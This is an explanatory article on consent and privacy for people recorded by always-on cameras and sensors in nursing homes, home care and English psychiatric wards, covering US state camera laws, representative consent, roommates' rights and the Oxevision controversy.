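# Consent and the People Recorded by Always-On AI Monitors in Care Settings

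## What always-on care monitors record, and whom

An always-on monitor is a camera, microphone or other sensor that runs continuously in a place of care, such as a nursing home, an assisted living facility or the private home of someone who needs daily help. Some monitors only record or transmit, while others have software that interprets the data, for instance by detecting that a person is getting out of bed and alerting a nurse or relative. Families install them to check on a parent, and care homes and home-care agencies install them to watch over the people in their care. The monitors also record roommates, care workers and visitors who share the space, often without anyone asking for their consent.

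Jackie Hourigan's case shows why a family might install a hidden camera. She was an 82-year-old widow with a failing memory when her children moved her into an assisted living facility in Edina, Minnesota, in 2011. According to KFF Health News' *Why Cameras Are Popping Up in Eldercare Facilities*, they often found her still in bed at midmorning, her clothes soaked because nobody had taken her to the toilet. Staff did not give her water or get her up for meals, and her weight fell to 94 pounds. She also had bruises on her arm that the family could not explain. They complained in person, by phone and by email, but got only excuses. Her daughter Jean Peters, a retired nurse-practitioner, then bought an inexpensive camera and, with her sisters, put it on top of the refrigerator in their mother's apartment. They worried that the facility might evict her if staff noticed it. This was covert monitoring,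 which means the installer hides the recording from some or all of the people being recorded.

The family watched on their phones as Hourigan went for hours without anyone changing her. They saw and heard one aide berate her and handle her roughly while dressing her. Another aide woke her for breakfast and then left, although Hourigan could not open the heavy apartment door to get to the dining room. Peters filed a police report and a lawsuit. After her mother's death in 2014, she helped found Elder Voice Advocates, which lobbied for a state law on cameras. Minnesota passed one in 2019.

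The aides never agreed to be recorded, but it is hard to see how the camera could have documented the shouting and rough handling if they had been able to opt out. Eilon Caspi, a gerontologist interviewed by KFF Health News, points out that people with dementia may be unable to report such incidents. Cameras are therefore often installed specifically to record workers, while roommates and visitors are usually recorded incidentally.

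### Who installs monitors, and what the devices do

The installer is whoever decides to place the monitor, whether that is the resident, a relative, the care home or a home-care agency. The installer usually chooses where the device points, who can watch and how long recordings are kept. A third party is anyone recorded who is neither the installer nor the person the monitor is meant to protect.

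Relatives mostly use ordinary consumer products. After a home-care nurse stole their mother's pain medication, Kari Shaw and her sisters put a motion-activated camera in her assisted living apartment in Maple Grove, Minnesota, as soon as she moved in. Such a camera only records, and it records an aide's movements as well as the mother's. Other families want contact more than evidence. Anne Swardson, who lives in Virginia and France, visits her 96-year-old mother in a Colorado memory care unit through an Echo Show, Amazon's screen with a camera and voice assistant. Her mother cannot press buttons, so the screen "just comes on", as Swardson told KFF Health News. This makes calls possible for her mother, but it also lets them begin without anyone in the room answering.

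When an institution installs the monitor, the purpose is more often to prevent falls. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of video monitoring in hospitals and residential aged care and sorts the systems into three models. In the first, technicians in a separate room watch live feeds of between six and fifteen patients at once, speak to them through two-way speakers and call a nurse when someone tries to get up. Every study of this model took place in a hospital, almost all of them American. In the second, existing nursing staff glance at a screen between other duties and receive no alerts. Half of the eight aged-care studies looked at this model. In the third, software replaces the watcher and raises the alerts. About a fifth of the studies covered this model, and all of those were small pilots. The review includes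 research published up to July 2025, so it probably understates how far automated products have now spread. It also contains little about how the people being monitored feel, because 86 percent of the studies concentrated on staff.

A newer function uses a model trained on images and text, which can turn footage into a sentence ("an aide helps the resident into a chair") or a summary of the day that a relative reads instead of watching the video. With a plain camera, someone has to watch the footage to learn what an aide or a visitor did, but a written summary may include it without anyone asking.

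Care homes also install monitors for reasons other than falls. Clara Berridge, a gerontologist at the University of Washington, told KFF Health News that she had seen facilities put cameras in every resident's room. A 2026 Arizona statute covers more elaborate monitors, which can track anyone who enters a resident's room. Under the statute, set out in the Arizona Legislature's *electronic monitoring; long-term care* (2026), each facility must tell the state health department whether it uses technology that can identify who enters and leaves a resident's room and follow that person's movement or activity inside.

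The state laws that deal specifically with these devices, called electronic monitoring laws, let residents of care facilities place recording devices in their rooms under certain conditions. They do not cover private houses, so a home-care agency that places a monitor in a client's house is subject to the general law on recording, privacy and employment.

### One room with two beds

In an invented case, Anna shares a two-bed room in a nursing home with Bea. Anna's daughter, who lives some hours away, puts a monitor on the shelf above Anna's bed. It has a camera and a microphone, alerts the daughter's phone when Anna gets up or falls, and writes a short summary each evening. Carl is the aide who washes and dresses both women on weekday mornings. Dina, a friend of Bea's, visits on Sundays.

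A camera that takes fifteen frames a second produces about 1.3 million images a day, and a microphone picks up whatever sound reaches it. Some systems replace the camera with a depth sensor, which measures the distance to each surface in view and so captures the shape of a body without the details of a face. The daughter can angle the camera towards Anna's bed, which may keep Bea out of most of the images. She can't aim an ordinary microphone in the same way, so it picks up Bea's conversations from across the room.

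The next step is detection, in which the software searches each frame for a human figure and typically estimates where the head, shoulders, hips and knees are. In the audio, it separates speech, a cry or a thud from background noise. When several people are in the room, it has to find each figure before it can identify Anna by her position near the bed or by her appearance. The monitor may therefore process Bea's image all day even if it never sends an alert about her.

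The software then classifies what it has found. The simplest method is geometric. One hospital study in the review by Stephen and colleagues used webcams with range sensors to draw "virtual bed rails", and an alert sounded when a patient crossed one. More elaborate software compares a sequence of postures with training examples and produces a score for each possible event, such as 0.83 for "getting out of bed". If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the event as real. A lower threshold catches more falls but also produces more false alerts.

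The alert goes to a phone or to a screen at the nurses' station. In several of the pilots, the nurse who opened it saw a stick figure or a blurred silhouette in place of the patient. This usefully protects people from being seen by whoever answers the alert, but a product that shows a silhouette can still store the original video. It can also keep only a line in a log, and nobody in the room can tell which it does. In Anna's case, the clips, alerts and evening summaries might all be stored on the manufacturer's servers, under an account that her daughter controls.

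The four people in the room know different things about this device. Anna's daughter has explained it to her, and on some days Anna remembers. Anna can object, though how much her objection counts depends on which state she lives in and on her ability to make the decision. She also has the most to gain, because the device could bring faster help after a fall and provide evidence if someone mistreats her, but it also means a camera is in the room while Carl undresses her.

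Bea may know only that there is a small white object on Anna's shelf. In many states with an electronic monitoring law she could refuse it; elsewhere that depends largely on the home's own policy. She gains almost nothing from the monitor, since the alerts concern Anna, although footage might happen to help her if an aide mistreated her within range. Yet she lives in the room as much as Anna does. A fact sheet from the federal Administration for Community Living's *Balancing Privacy & Protection* warns residents that a camera would record them and any roommate "all the time" in their own room, including while they get help with dressing or talk to a doctor. Her situation is common. The Florida House of Representatives' *Electronic Monitoring Devices in Long-term Care Facilities* (2025), a staff analysis of a camera bill, counted 85,646 licensed nursing-home beds in that state, with 13,612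 in private rooms and the other 84 percent in shared ones.

Carl knows about the monitor if his manager has told him or he has read a sign. He can ask for a different assignment, but if the home refuses, he must work on camera or leave. The footage could clear him if a resident accused him falsely, but it could also get him dismissed for a clumsy moment at the end of a double shift. Dina knows only what she can read on the door. She can stay outside, but then she can't see Bea in Bea's own room. If she goes in, she gets nothing in return for being recorded. If she and Bea talk about a will or a diagnosis, the microphone picks that up too. Lisa Sanders of LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, raised a similar worry with KFF Health News about visits on spiritual, legal or financial matters.

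The daughter, who made the decision, appears on the recordings only when she visits.

### Consent, notice and implied consent

Informed consent is agreement by a person who understands what the installer proposes, can decide and is free to refuse. A signature is little proof of informed consent if any of these conditions is missing. Notice means telling people that a monitor records or may record them, without asking for their agreement. Implied consent is agreement that someone else infers from a person's conduct, such as entering a room or staying in a job.

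Suppose the home gives Bea a form, explains that the camera takes in part of her bed and the microphone picks up her conversations, and promises that she keeps her place whichever way she answers. If she understands this and signs, she has consented. If she says no, the monitor stays off or one of the two women moves to another room. The practical test for telling consent from notice is whether the person's answer changes what happens, and Bea's does. Dina gets a sign on the door, and the recording continues whether or not she reads it. If the home later argues that Dina agreed by walking in, it is relying on implied consent, and the argument assumes that she saw the sign and had an acceptable alternative. The same argument about Carl assumes that he could have turned down the shift. How good these inferences are depends on what would have happened to the person for refusing, which is different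 for a Sunday visitor than for an aide with rent to pay.

Most electronic monitoring laws require consent only from the people who live in the room. KFF Health News found that most require written consent from the resident and any roommates, while only some require signs to warn staff and visitors. A Kentucky General Assembly bill, *An Act relating to long-term care facilities* (2026), required a roommate's agreement before any installation and let the roommate set conditions, such as pointing the device away from her bed. For everyone else, it required only a notice at the entrance to the room.

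This division is based on residence and only loosely matches how much each person is recorded. An aide who works in five monitored rooms may spend most of a shift on camera and still receive only notice. There is a reasonable case for treating residents differently, since they sleep and undress in the room and cannot go home at the end of the day. It is harder to decide whether that justifies giving workers and visitors so little choice, and the answer may differ between the two groups.

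### Federal privacy rights and the spread of state laws

Federal law gives nursing-home residents a right to personal privacy, which *Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space* (Levy, Kilgour and Berridge, 2019) traces to the Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987. Congress passed the Act in response to concerns about abuse and neglect. It applies to facilities that accept Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes that fund care for about three quarters of nursing-home residents. Its regulations extend the right to a resident's room, treatment, letters, telephone calls, personal care and visits. Neither the Act nor its regulations cover in-room cameras. Levy and colleagues found no federal law that did, and a more recent guide, ElderLawAnswers' *The Rise of 'Granny Cams' in Long-Term Care Facilities*, also reports no overarching federal law that specifically addresses them.

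Anna and Bea therefore have the same federal right in the room they share. That right does not settle what the nursing home should do when Anna's daughter wants a camera and Bea does not, so the states have had to make their own rules for this.

In 2001, Texas became the first state to set rules for cameras that families place in nursing home rooms. By January 2019, Levy and colleagues counted seven states with rules in force: Illinois, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas, Utah and Washington. In states without a statute, families and facilities disputed the use of cameras case by case. In 2017, Lisa Papp-Richards put a $199 camera in the room of her mother, Mary Ann Papp, at a nursing home in Bemidji, Minnesota. According to the family's complaint, staff unplugged the camera and turned it away from the bed while they worked, and Papp's son-in-law eventually bolted it to the furniture.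 The Minnesota Department of Health sided with the family that May. Levy and colleagues describe this as the first ruling to affirm a family's right to use such a camera.

States then began passing laws more quickly. KFF Health News listed eighteen states with laws by spring 2025, adding Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, Missouri, Nevada, North Dakota, Ohio, Rhode Island, South Dakota, Virginia and Wyoming to the earlier seven. Lori Smetanka of the National Consumer Voice for Quality Long-Term Care, an advocacy group, attributed much of the increase to the pandemic, which locked families out of facilities for months. Florida House staff compared all fifty states in February 2025 and counted nineteen with laws covering nursing homes, seventeen of which also covered assisted living. Their analysis does not name the states, so it is unclear why their count is one higher.

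Since then legislators have mostly widened existing laws. Nevada's 2023 law covered skilled nursing facilities but left out assisted living and memory care, and The Nevada Globe's *Lombardo Signs Law Protecting Seniors After Years of Abuse Scandals* reports that a later act allowed monitoring in private rooms. On 8 April 2026, Virginia's governor approved a bill that requires consent from residents and their roommates. Its provisions take effect only once the state's social services department has regulations in force, according to LegiList's *SB 409* (2026).

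Connecticut, which already allowed cameras in nursing homes, followed on 20 May 2026 with a law that passed both chambers unanimously and took effect on 1 October. Connecticut Public's *'What's going on with mom'* (2026) describes the law as covering assisted living, but the title and text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Technology for Virtual Monitoring* (2026) refer to residential care homes. In testimony for the bill, the state's long-term care ombudsman, Mairead Painter, wrote that her office still receives complaints of people moving, covering or unplugging residents' devices. Some staff evidently object to cameras even where residents have a legal right to them. The Papp family had described similar interference in Minnesota nine years earlier.

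The latest of these is the Illinois extension, which the governor signed on 26 June 2026. It gives residents of assisted living and shared housing the right to electronic monitoring that nursing-home residents in the state have had since 2016. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Hinshaw's *Right to Electronic Monitoring Extended to Illinois Assisted and Shared Living Facilities* explains. The Herald-Whig's *New Illinois law expands optional camera use in assisted living facilities* (2026), which puts the number of additional people at 28,600, wrongly reported in July that they "now have" this right. The amended statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0494*, defines a monitoring device as a fixed video camera, an audio recorder or both. A depth sensor that produces no video may well fall outside that definition, and the definition does not distinguish a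 camera that only records from one whose software interprets the images.

Attempts to legislate on in-room cameras in other states have not succeeded. Florida law neither authorises nor forbids the cameras, and two bills to change this have failed. The 2025 bill died in the House Judiciary Committee on 16 June 2025, according to the Florida Senate (2025). Its successor died in its first subcommittee on 13 March 2026, according to the bill history in the Florida Senate's *HB 651* (2025). Kentucky's bill went to the House health committee on 3 February 2026, and the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 491* (2026) lists no action after that.

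Arizona came closest. In 2025 a camera bill passed the state's House for the second year running but never got a floor vote in the Senate, which its sponsor blamed on opposition from care providers. In 2026 supporters tried again by replacing the entire text of a bill about funding for a hiking trail. The new version would have given residents a right to monitor their rooms if their roommates consented in writing. It passed the House by 41 votes to 11 on 22 April, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1041*. It then stalled, according to Hoodline's *Nursing Home Cameras Snubbed Again At Arizona Capitol* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report that relies on coverage by the television station ABC15. The disclosure statute mentioned earlier became law instead, on 19 June. Facilities had until 1 December 2026 to tell the health department whether they allow residents'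 cameras and whether they use monitors of their own, and the department must publish the answers. Families can now find out a home's policy before choosing it, but the statute doesn't give anyone a right to install a camera or give roommates a right to refuse one.

None of the 2025 and 2026 laws described here adds a state to the list of those that give residents a right to in-room monitoring. The count of nineteen dates from February 2025, and another state may have passed a law since then, so nineteen is best read as a minimum for December 2026. ElderLawAnswers advises that in states without a law or guideline, the decision may rest with the facility. In those states, a single nursing home's policy can determine whether Anna's daughter may keep her monitor and whether anyone has to ask Bea about it.

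## The watched resident's consent, and who may give it

Anna agreed when her daughter explained the monitor to her, but that may not amount to informed consent. Consent requires understanding, capacity and freedom to refuse. Because the monitor runs day and night for months, she must also be able to change her mind later and have it switched off. Many residents would struggle to meet at least one of these conditions. According to a figure cited by Levy and colleagues, 50.4 percent of American nursing-home residents have Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia.

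### Whether Anna's agreement counts

NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, issued *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* in February 2025. Under these principles, staff must explain, in a form that suits the person, what a device does and why, and how the hospital will collect, store and use the data.

Suppose Anna's daughter told her the monitor was a camera in case she falls. That is true, but it leaves out the microphone, the evening summaries and the company whose servers hold them. The daughter may not know how long the company keeps recordings, so she couldn't tell Anna that either. A useful explanation could still be short, such as "The camera films you all the time, even when Carl washes you, and I can watch it on my phone." Someone with moderate dementia may well understand that on a good day.

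Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so a diagnosis of dementia doesn't settle whether Anna has it. She may be unable to manage her bank account but still able to decide whether she wants a camera over her bed. When a patient's capacity comes and goes, NHS England expects staff to assess it at the time of the decision and again if her condition changes. If she regains capacity, they must ask for her consent to continue.

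Consent is easier to apply to an operation than to a monitor. Consent to a hip replacement covers one event, but if Anna agrees to a monitor on a Tuesday afternoon, her consent also has to cover three o'clock on Thursday morning, when she wakes, sees a light on the shelf and doesn't know what it is. Her consent seems to survive sleep and forgetting if she accepts the device again each time someone reminds her. The case for relying on it is much weaker if she is upset every time she finds out, because her distress is better evidence of what she wants than a form she signed in the spring.

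It is also doubtful that Anna is free to refuse. She relies on her daughter for visits and on the home for nearly everything else. Levy and colleagues write that nursing homes effectively hold residents "hostage", because moving is so difficult for them and their families. Anna may therefore agree in order to keep the peace. Nobody can remove this dependence, but her daughter can tell her plainly that the visits will continue either way, and the home can promise that a refusal won't affect her care.

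To withdraw consent, Anna has to remember that the device exists, find someone to tell and have that person act. If she can't do this in words, she may put a cardigan over the lens. Some staff reportedly cover cameras too, so the home would have to find out whether a covered lens was Anna's objection or an aide's. A shutter that Anna can close herself would make it easier to tell, although she would still need reminding that the shutter was there.

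### The argument for a representative's consent

When Anna can't meet these conditions, her daughter may offer to consent for her. The argument that this settles the matter goes roughly as follows:

1. Anna lacks the capacity to decide about the monitor.
2. The law entitles her daughter, as her representative, to make decisions that Anna can no longer make.
3. Whether to have a monitor is one of those decisions.
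4. The daughter understands the proposal, is free to refuse it, and decides as Anna would have done or, if nobody can know that, for Anna's good.
5. The daughter's consent therefore has the same force as Anna's own, and nobody needs to ask Anna.

This argument has considerable merit, and doctors rely on the same reasoning when they treat people with advanced dementia. If only a resident's own consent counted, residents without capacity could never have a monitor, yet Levy and colleagues note that researchers think abuse is dramatically underreported among people with cognitive impairment. If relatives can't decide for these residents, the decision may pass to the home, whose own staff the camera would record.

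Still, families and homes often assume, without checking, that Anna lacks capacity and that her daughter can consent for her. Anna's diagnosis doesn't establish that she lacks capacity for this decision, and her daughter isn't necessarily her representative. Under the English guidance, only a court-appointed welfare deputy or someone with a valid lasting power of attorney can consent for an adult who lacks capacity. If there is no such person, staff follow a best-interests process with the patient's family, carers or advocate. Even if her daughter holds a power of attorney, Anna may have signed it years ago with hospital treatment in mind, and it would be hard to read it as permission to film her bedroom.

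The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. They might establish that the daughter has the authority to decide, but not that Anna's reaction has stopped mattering. A person can hate having a camera pointed at her even if she can't weigh the risk of a fall against the loss of privacy.

### Where the representative's interests differ from the resident's

Anna's daughter is both the installer and the representative. She chose the product, and it reassures her on nights when she can't visit. When a surgeon proposes an operation and a relative answers for the patient, at least two people have considered it. Here the same person proposes and accepts the monitor. Relatives often make decisions that also suit themselves, such as choosing a care home near their own house, and many of those decisions are good. The daughter's conflict of interest doesn't show that the monitor is wrong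 for Anna, but it is a good reason for someone else to review the decision.

Even a devoted daughter may want something that Anna would not. She will probably worry a lot about a fall that nobody notices until morning. Anna may have always locked the bathroom door, and might have accepted some risk of lying on the floor for an hour to have a room without a camera. If Anna said anything like that while she was well, it should count for more than her daughter's anxiety. Often she won't have said anything, and her daughter's guess will be influenced by her own fears.

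Who may see the footage is a separate problem. Levy and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the expectations attached to the people and roles involved. Anna may not mind Carl seeing her undressed, since washing her is his job, but she might be mortified if her daughter saw the same thing on a phone. If the daughter consents to this as Anna's representative, she is approving a disclosure to herself. Giving the home sole control of the footage isn't obviously safer, since Levy and colleagues point out that nursing-home staff elsewhere have shared intimate photos and videos of residents from their own phones. A better arrangement might let the daughter open a clip only after an alert, with the camera off during washing.

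In the worst case, the representative is the abuser. Levy and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of older Americans experience abuse, neglect or financial exploitation across all settings, and they report that no reliable figure exists for nursing homes. The estimate doesn't show how often a legal representative is responsible. News coverage concentrates on abuse in facilities, which may lead people to underestimate abuse by relatives. If a son's signature counted as his mother's consent, he could lawfully install a microphone in her room even while he was emptying her bank account. He could then listen to what she told a social worker and delete any clip that counted against him.

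### Illinois and Washington

Levy and colleagues compared the rules of seven states in 2019, and two of those states guard against these problems in different ways. The details of the rules may have changed since.

In Illinois, Anna's physician must first find that she can't understand what the monitoring involves and what could follow from it. Her daughter must then explain the monitor and the right to refuse it to Anna, and ask whether she wants it. An employee of the home must be present for this conversation. If Anna objects, in words or by some other sign, her daughter can't consent on her behalf.

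The physician's finding is about this particular decision, so a family cannot treat a diagnosis as proof of incapacity. The rule on objections is more unusual, because Anna's objection can legally block the monitor even if she is unable to give valid consent. That rule works well when a relative has never asked her.

It also has drawbacks. Anna might refuse because she mistakes the device for something dangerous, or because a rough aide has told her to. The employee who witnesses the conversation can confirm that the daughter asked fairly, but also works for the organisation that the camera might embarrass. And a resident with very advanced dementia may not respond at all, so if only an objection can stop the monitoring, her silence allows it.

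Washington's rule depends on whether the device records sound. A resident's ordinary decision-maker may consent to video without audio, but a representative needs a court order that specifically allows them to consent to audio. The judge is independent of the family and the home, and can ask who wants the recording and why. Having to answer those questions should deter some exploitative relatives.

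But a court order takes time and usually money, so many families will probably settle for silent video. They could then lose important evidence. A silent camera would have missed the aide berating Jackie Hourigan. The different rules for sound and video also seem to come more from the law on recording conversations than from what residents mind most. Anna may mind a silent film of herself being washed far more than a recording of her small talk with Bea, but in Washington her daughter needs a court order only to record the small talk.

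Illinois better protects residents from a relative who overrides them, while Washington better protects them from a relative with bad motives, but only for audio recording. The Illinois conversation with the resident looks more useful as a general requirement because it takes a few minutes and applies to cameras as well as microphones. An independent check is still needed when the representative is also the installer.

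### Oxevision: switched on unless the patient objects

In English psychiatric wards, the hospital usually installs the monitors, and a public inquiry is now considering consent to bedroom cameras. The disputed system, Oxevision, measures a patient's pulse and breathing with an infrared camera on the bedroom wall, and can alert staff when someone leaves the room or stays in the toilet for a long time. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, reports in *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* that the maker, formerly Oxehealth, is now LIO, and that people call the product both Oxevision and LIO. About half of England's mental health trusts, the organisations that run these hospitals, have used it, according to inquiry data in Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

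To give informed consent, a patient needs to know what the camera records as well as what staff see. Wilkinson (2026), in *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, describes one trust's consent leaflet, which explains that the camera can't see into the bathroom and doesn't record sound. Staff can open a 15-second image when they check pulse and breathing. But Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, reports that the camera films around the clock and records clear video. A patient told only about the 15-second image could easily misunderstand what she was agreeing to.

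Some hospitals did not ask for patients' consent when they began using these monitors. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) describes the rules at four trusts. North East London started in 2021 with a seclusion suite, where staff isolate a patient from others. Its first procedure required staff to tell patients and their families about the system but did not require them to obtain consent. If a patient objected, the clinical team would discuss it and switch the camera off if they thought that was safe. South London and Maudsley used signs and information sessions for its seclusion room, and patients could object.

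Under an opt-out rule like this, the camera runs unless the patient asks staff to stop it, whereas an opt-in rule keeps it off until she agrees. The case for opt-out is strongest when someone is very unwell and at immediate risk. Evah Marufu, director of nursing at East London, told the inquiry that patients in seclusion often can't discuss consent meaningfully, and her trust thinks that asking every time could delay safety monitoring and increase distress. East London uses the system only in seclusion areas and has no standard process for seeking consent.

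That is a serious reason to act quickly in an emergency, but it doesn't justify keeping the camera on after the patient has calmed down and asked for it to be turned off. At East London she can't opt out unless the clinicians agree, so in effect she has only notice and a right to complain.

Oxford Health took the opposite approach from the start. On its ordinary wards, staff leave the camera off until the patient consents, although they may override her wishes if she lacks capacity and they judge monitoring to be in her best interests. The trust reported generally positive feedback from patients and staff, but its analysis was limited in scope and hampered by the loss of clinical computer systems. The system was due to be in 25 of the trust's 26 mental health wards by June 2026, so an opt-in rule evidently doesn't prevent wide use.

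North East London had also moved to opt-in by October 2023, with the camera off by default outside seclusion rooms and places of safety. In July 2025, however, its reviewers found little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing a consent rule. The default had changed, but the staff asking for consent still controlled much of patients' daily lives. The reviewers recommended removing the system from all patient bedrooms. The trust has since stopped using it on most wards but keeps it in seclusion and emergency assessment rooms, where it is on by default.

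### The campaign and the official guidance

Stop Oxevision, a campaign led by people with experience of psychiatric wards, wants the cameras removed entirely. Wilkinson notes that some patients had reported being so frightened of them that they slept in the bathroom or the corridor. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) complains that regulators spent years passing responsibility to one another, and that NHS England had known of concerns for more than five and a half years. NHS England wrote to trusts about the systems in September 2023 and published its principles in February 2025.

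Under those principles, staff must always seek consent from a patient who has the capacity to give it, rather than switch a system on for a whole ward and wait for objections. They must also review the use of the system with her regularly. She must receive a copy of her care plan, which must explain how she can withdraw consent. NHS England warns that applying a technology to everyone on a ward could be unlawful. The guidance covers wards for older adults, where some patients have dementia, but not care homes.

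NSUN called the principles vague and objected that they ask trusts to act lawfully and ethically without obliging them to. This criticism is partly fair because, although the principles draw on binding human rights and data protection law, NHS England left each trust to judge whether its own use complied.

In August 2025, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, set out what its inspectors expect in *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*. They expect a care plan or risk assessment for each patient, visible signs and no covert monitoring. For patients not detained under the Mental Health Act, they also look for consent or a best-interests assessment. For detained patients, they look at whether staff have considered the patient's views. This is a weaker test than NHS England's, which makes no exception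 for detained patients, so a hospital could apparently satisfy inspectors on this point without meeting the national guidance.

In *Vision based monitoring systems*, the CQC also tells providers not to use these systems for continuous monitoring to protect people from abuse, neglect or crime. Many families install cameras in American nursing homes for that purpose. The CQC does accept that, in exceptional cases, a recording may help to corroborate an allegation of abuse by staff.

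### Miss B and the inquiry

In April 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS, partly upheld one from a woman known as Miss B. She had entered a ward run by Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust in 2021. By her account, nobody asked for her consent, there was no information on the ward about the monitoring system, and staff contradicted one another about whether it was recording her. She asked them to turn it off and they refused.

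The ombudsman found that the trust had failed to seek Miss B's consent, inform her adequately, switch the camera off when she asked, or keep proper records of how it used the system in her care. The monitoring had worsened her anxiety and fear, and the trust had to pay her £925. She had too little information to consent and no effective way to refuse or withdraw. Her case also shows that opt-out rules can fail, because the camera stayed on after she objected.

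The trust apologised and said it was changing how it obtained consent. Wilkinson reports that the ombudsman's chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, said the technology could greatly improve health outcomes if hospitals followed national guidelines. NHS England told all mental health trusts to review their use of such systems.

LIO argues that unmonitored bedrooms expose acutely ill patients to severe and immediate risks. It told Williamson that its system had flagged 935 incidents involving ligatures and 436 of self-harm on the Essex trust's wards. With that many alerts, a nurse might understandably want the system, but a count of alerts can't show how many incidents staff would otherwise have missed. Laura Cozens, the company's head of patient safety, accepted at the inquiry that filming a patient 24 hours a day could be a very significant invasion of privacy.

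Separately from Miss B's complaint, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is investigating the company. Campaigners had asked it to examine whether patients' data was lawfully collected, processed, retained and accessed. The regulator does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

The Lampard Inquiry, which is examining more than 2,000 deaths of people under mental health services in Essex, heard further evidence on Oxevision in July and October 2026. Campaigners told the inquiry that staff had relied on the cameras instead of checking on patients in person, and that some patients had died as a result. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision, bereaved families and the charity INQUEST want an interim recommendation to remove the system nationwide. The chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, said she would make interim recommendations on matters that might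 pose an urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*. She does not appear to have announced a decision on Oxevision yet. NHS England has referred ten trusts to the CQC after the campaigners carried out their own review.

### Consent to monitoring that has no good reason

Rachel Harger, a solicitor who represents Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that "consent is not a cure-all". In her view, patients can meaningfully consent only to something that is clinically justified and properly explained. If a hospital has no evidence-based reason to film people in their bedrooms all day, asking their permission becomes a formality.

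One reply is that adults may agree to things that do them no good. If Anna had capacity and wanted a camera because it made her feel less alone, it would be odd to require a clinical trial first. But a hospital that offers monitoring as part of treatment implies that it expects the patient to benefit. If it has no good grounds for expecting this, the patient's consent rests on a misleading explanation. NHS England therefore requires trusts to assess the evidence before they buy a system, as well as to seek consent. A review it commissioned found that the evidence did not support using surveillance technologies to improve safety on these wards.

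Harger's objection is harder to answer when somebody else consents. Anna may put up with a pointless camera to please her daughter, but her daughter should not accept one on Anna's behalf, because a representative's authority exists to serve the person she represents. The daughter should be able to name the problem the monitor will address before she signs. If Anna had fallen twice on the way to the toilet at night, that would be a reason for an alert when she leaves her bed, and a pressure sensor under the mattress might provide one without filming her.

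## Roommates: consent as a right to refuse

Of the three people whom the monitor on Anna's shelf records incidentally, only Bea is likely to have a legal right to stop it. All seven state laws that Levy and colleagues compared in 2019 required written consent from a roommate or her representative before monitoring could begin. Where such a law applies, Bea can keep the monitor off by refusing to sign.

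Bea is treated differently from Carl and Dina mainly because she lives in the room. Asking her is also practical, since a two-bed room has only one roommate, while many workers and visitors may pass through it in a month. A less obvious reason is that her signature protects the nursing home. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Authorized Electronic Monitoring* requires a roommate's consent form to release the home from civil liability for any violation of her privacy through the device. In Texas, Bea would therefore give up a possible legal claim along with some of her privacy, and get very little in return.

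### Whether a roommate should have a veto

The argument for the veto is that the room is Bea's home as well as Anna's, and nobody should film or listen to a person in her own home without her agreement. A monitor can't watch Anna's bed without also picking up Bea, so Anna's daughter may not switch one on unless Bea agrees.

Bea already has limited privacy, since she didn't choose Anna as a roommate, can't lock the door, and has staff walking in at all hours. A camera would reduce it further, because an aide who comes in at night leaves again, while a camera keeps a record that people Bea has never met can replay. A harder problem is that Anna lives there too. If the two women have an equal claim to the room, it isn't obvious why Bea's refusal should defeat Anna's wish. Probably the best answer is that a refusal leaves Anna with the care she already had, while an installation takes privacy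 away from Bea. That answer works well when the daughter mainly wants reassurance, but badly if an aide is hitting Anna at night, because a refusal could then let the abuse continue.

So the rule against recording people at home without their agreement is better understood as a strong presumption, which serious danger might override but ordinary worry does not.

Some devices can monitor Anna without monitoring Bea. A pressure pad under Anna's mattress reveals nothing about Bea, so Bea has no good reason to veto it. A camera or microphone is much more likely to record them both. Minnesota took some account of this difference when it drafted its law. The Minnesota Elder Justice Center's *Electronic Monitoring Workgroup Report* (2018) records the discussions of a group that included care providers, state agencies and the organisation that Jackie Hourigan's daughter helped found. The group defined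 a monitoring device as one that captures audio or video, and deliberately excluded bed sensors.

### Anna and Bea under Minnesota's law

Suppose that Anna and Bea share a room in a Minnesota nursing home. Under section 144.6502 of the Minnesota Statutes, *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities*, Anna's daughter must get Bea's written consent on a form before switching the monitor on. If Bea is able to make the decision, only she can sign. If Bea's medical professional finds that she currently isn't able to, her representative may sign for her, with safeguards much like those in Illinois. The representative must ask Bea first, and her objection blocks the monitor. The form must then show when Bea was asked, who was present and what authority the representative has.

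Bea can attach conditions to her consent. The standard ones on Minnesota's form include no sound, no video and no broadcasting. She can also require someone to switch the device off or cover the lens during medical examinations, dressing and bathing, and to switch it off for visits. The form doesn't list pointing the camera away from her, but she can write in any condition she likes. Texas law expressly lets a roommate require this, and lets her limit or forbid sound. Bea might agree to the monitor on condition that the microphone stays off, the lens faces Anna's side of the room and the device is switched off when Dina visits on Sundays.

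Bea could easily miss that her signature also authorises Anna to use the recordings, including any that show Bea. Anna or her daughter may share them to address a concern about any resident's health, safety or welfare, and a court may admit them as evidence. The statute gives Bea no express right to see the footage or have it deleted.

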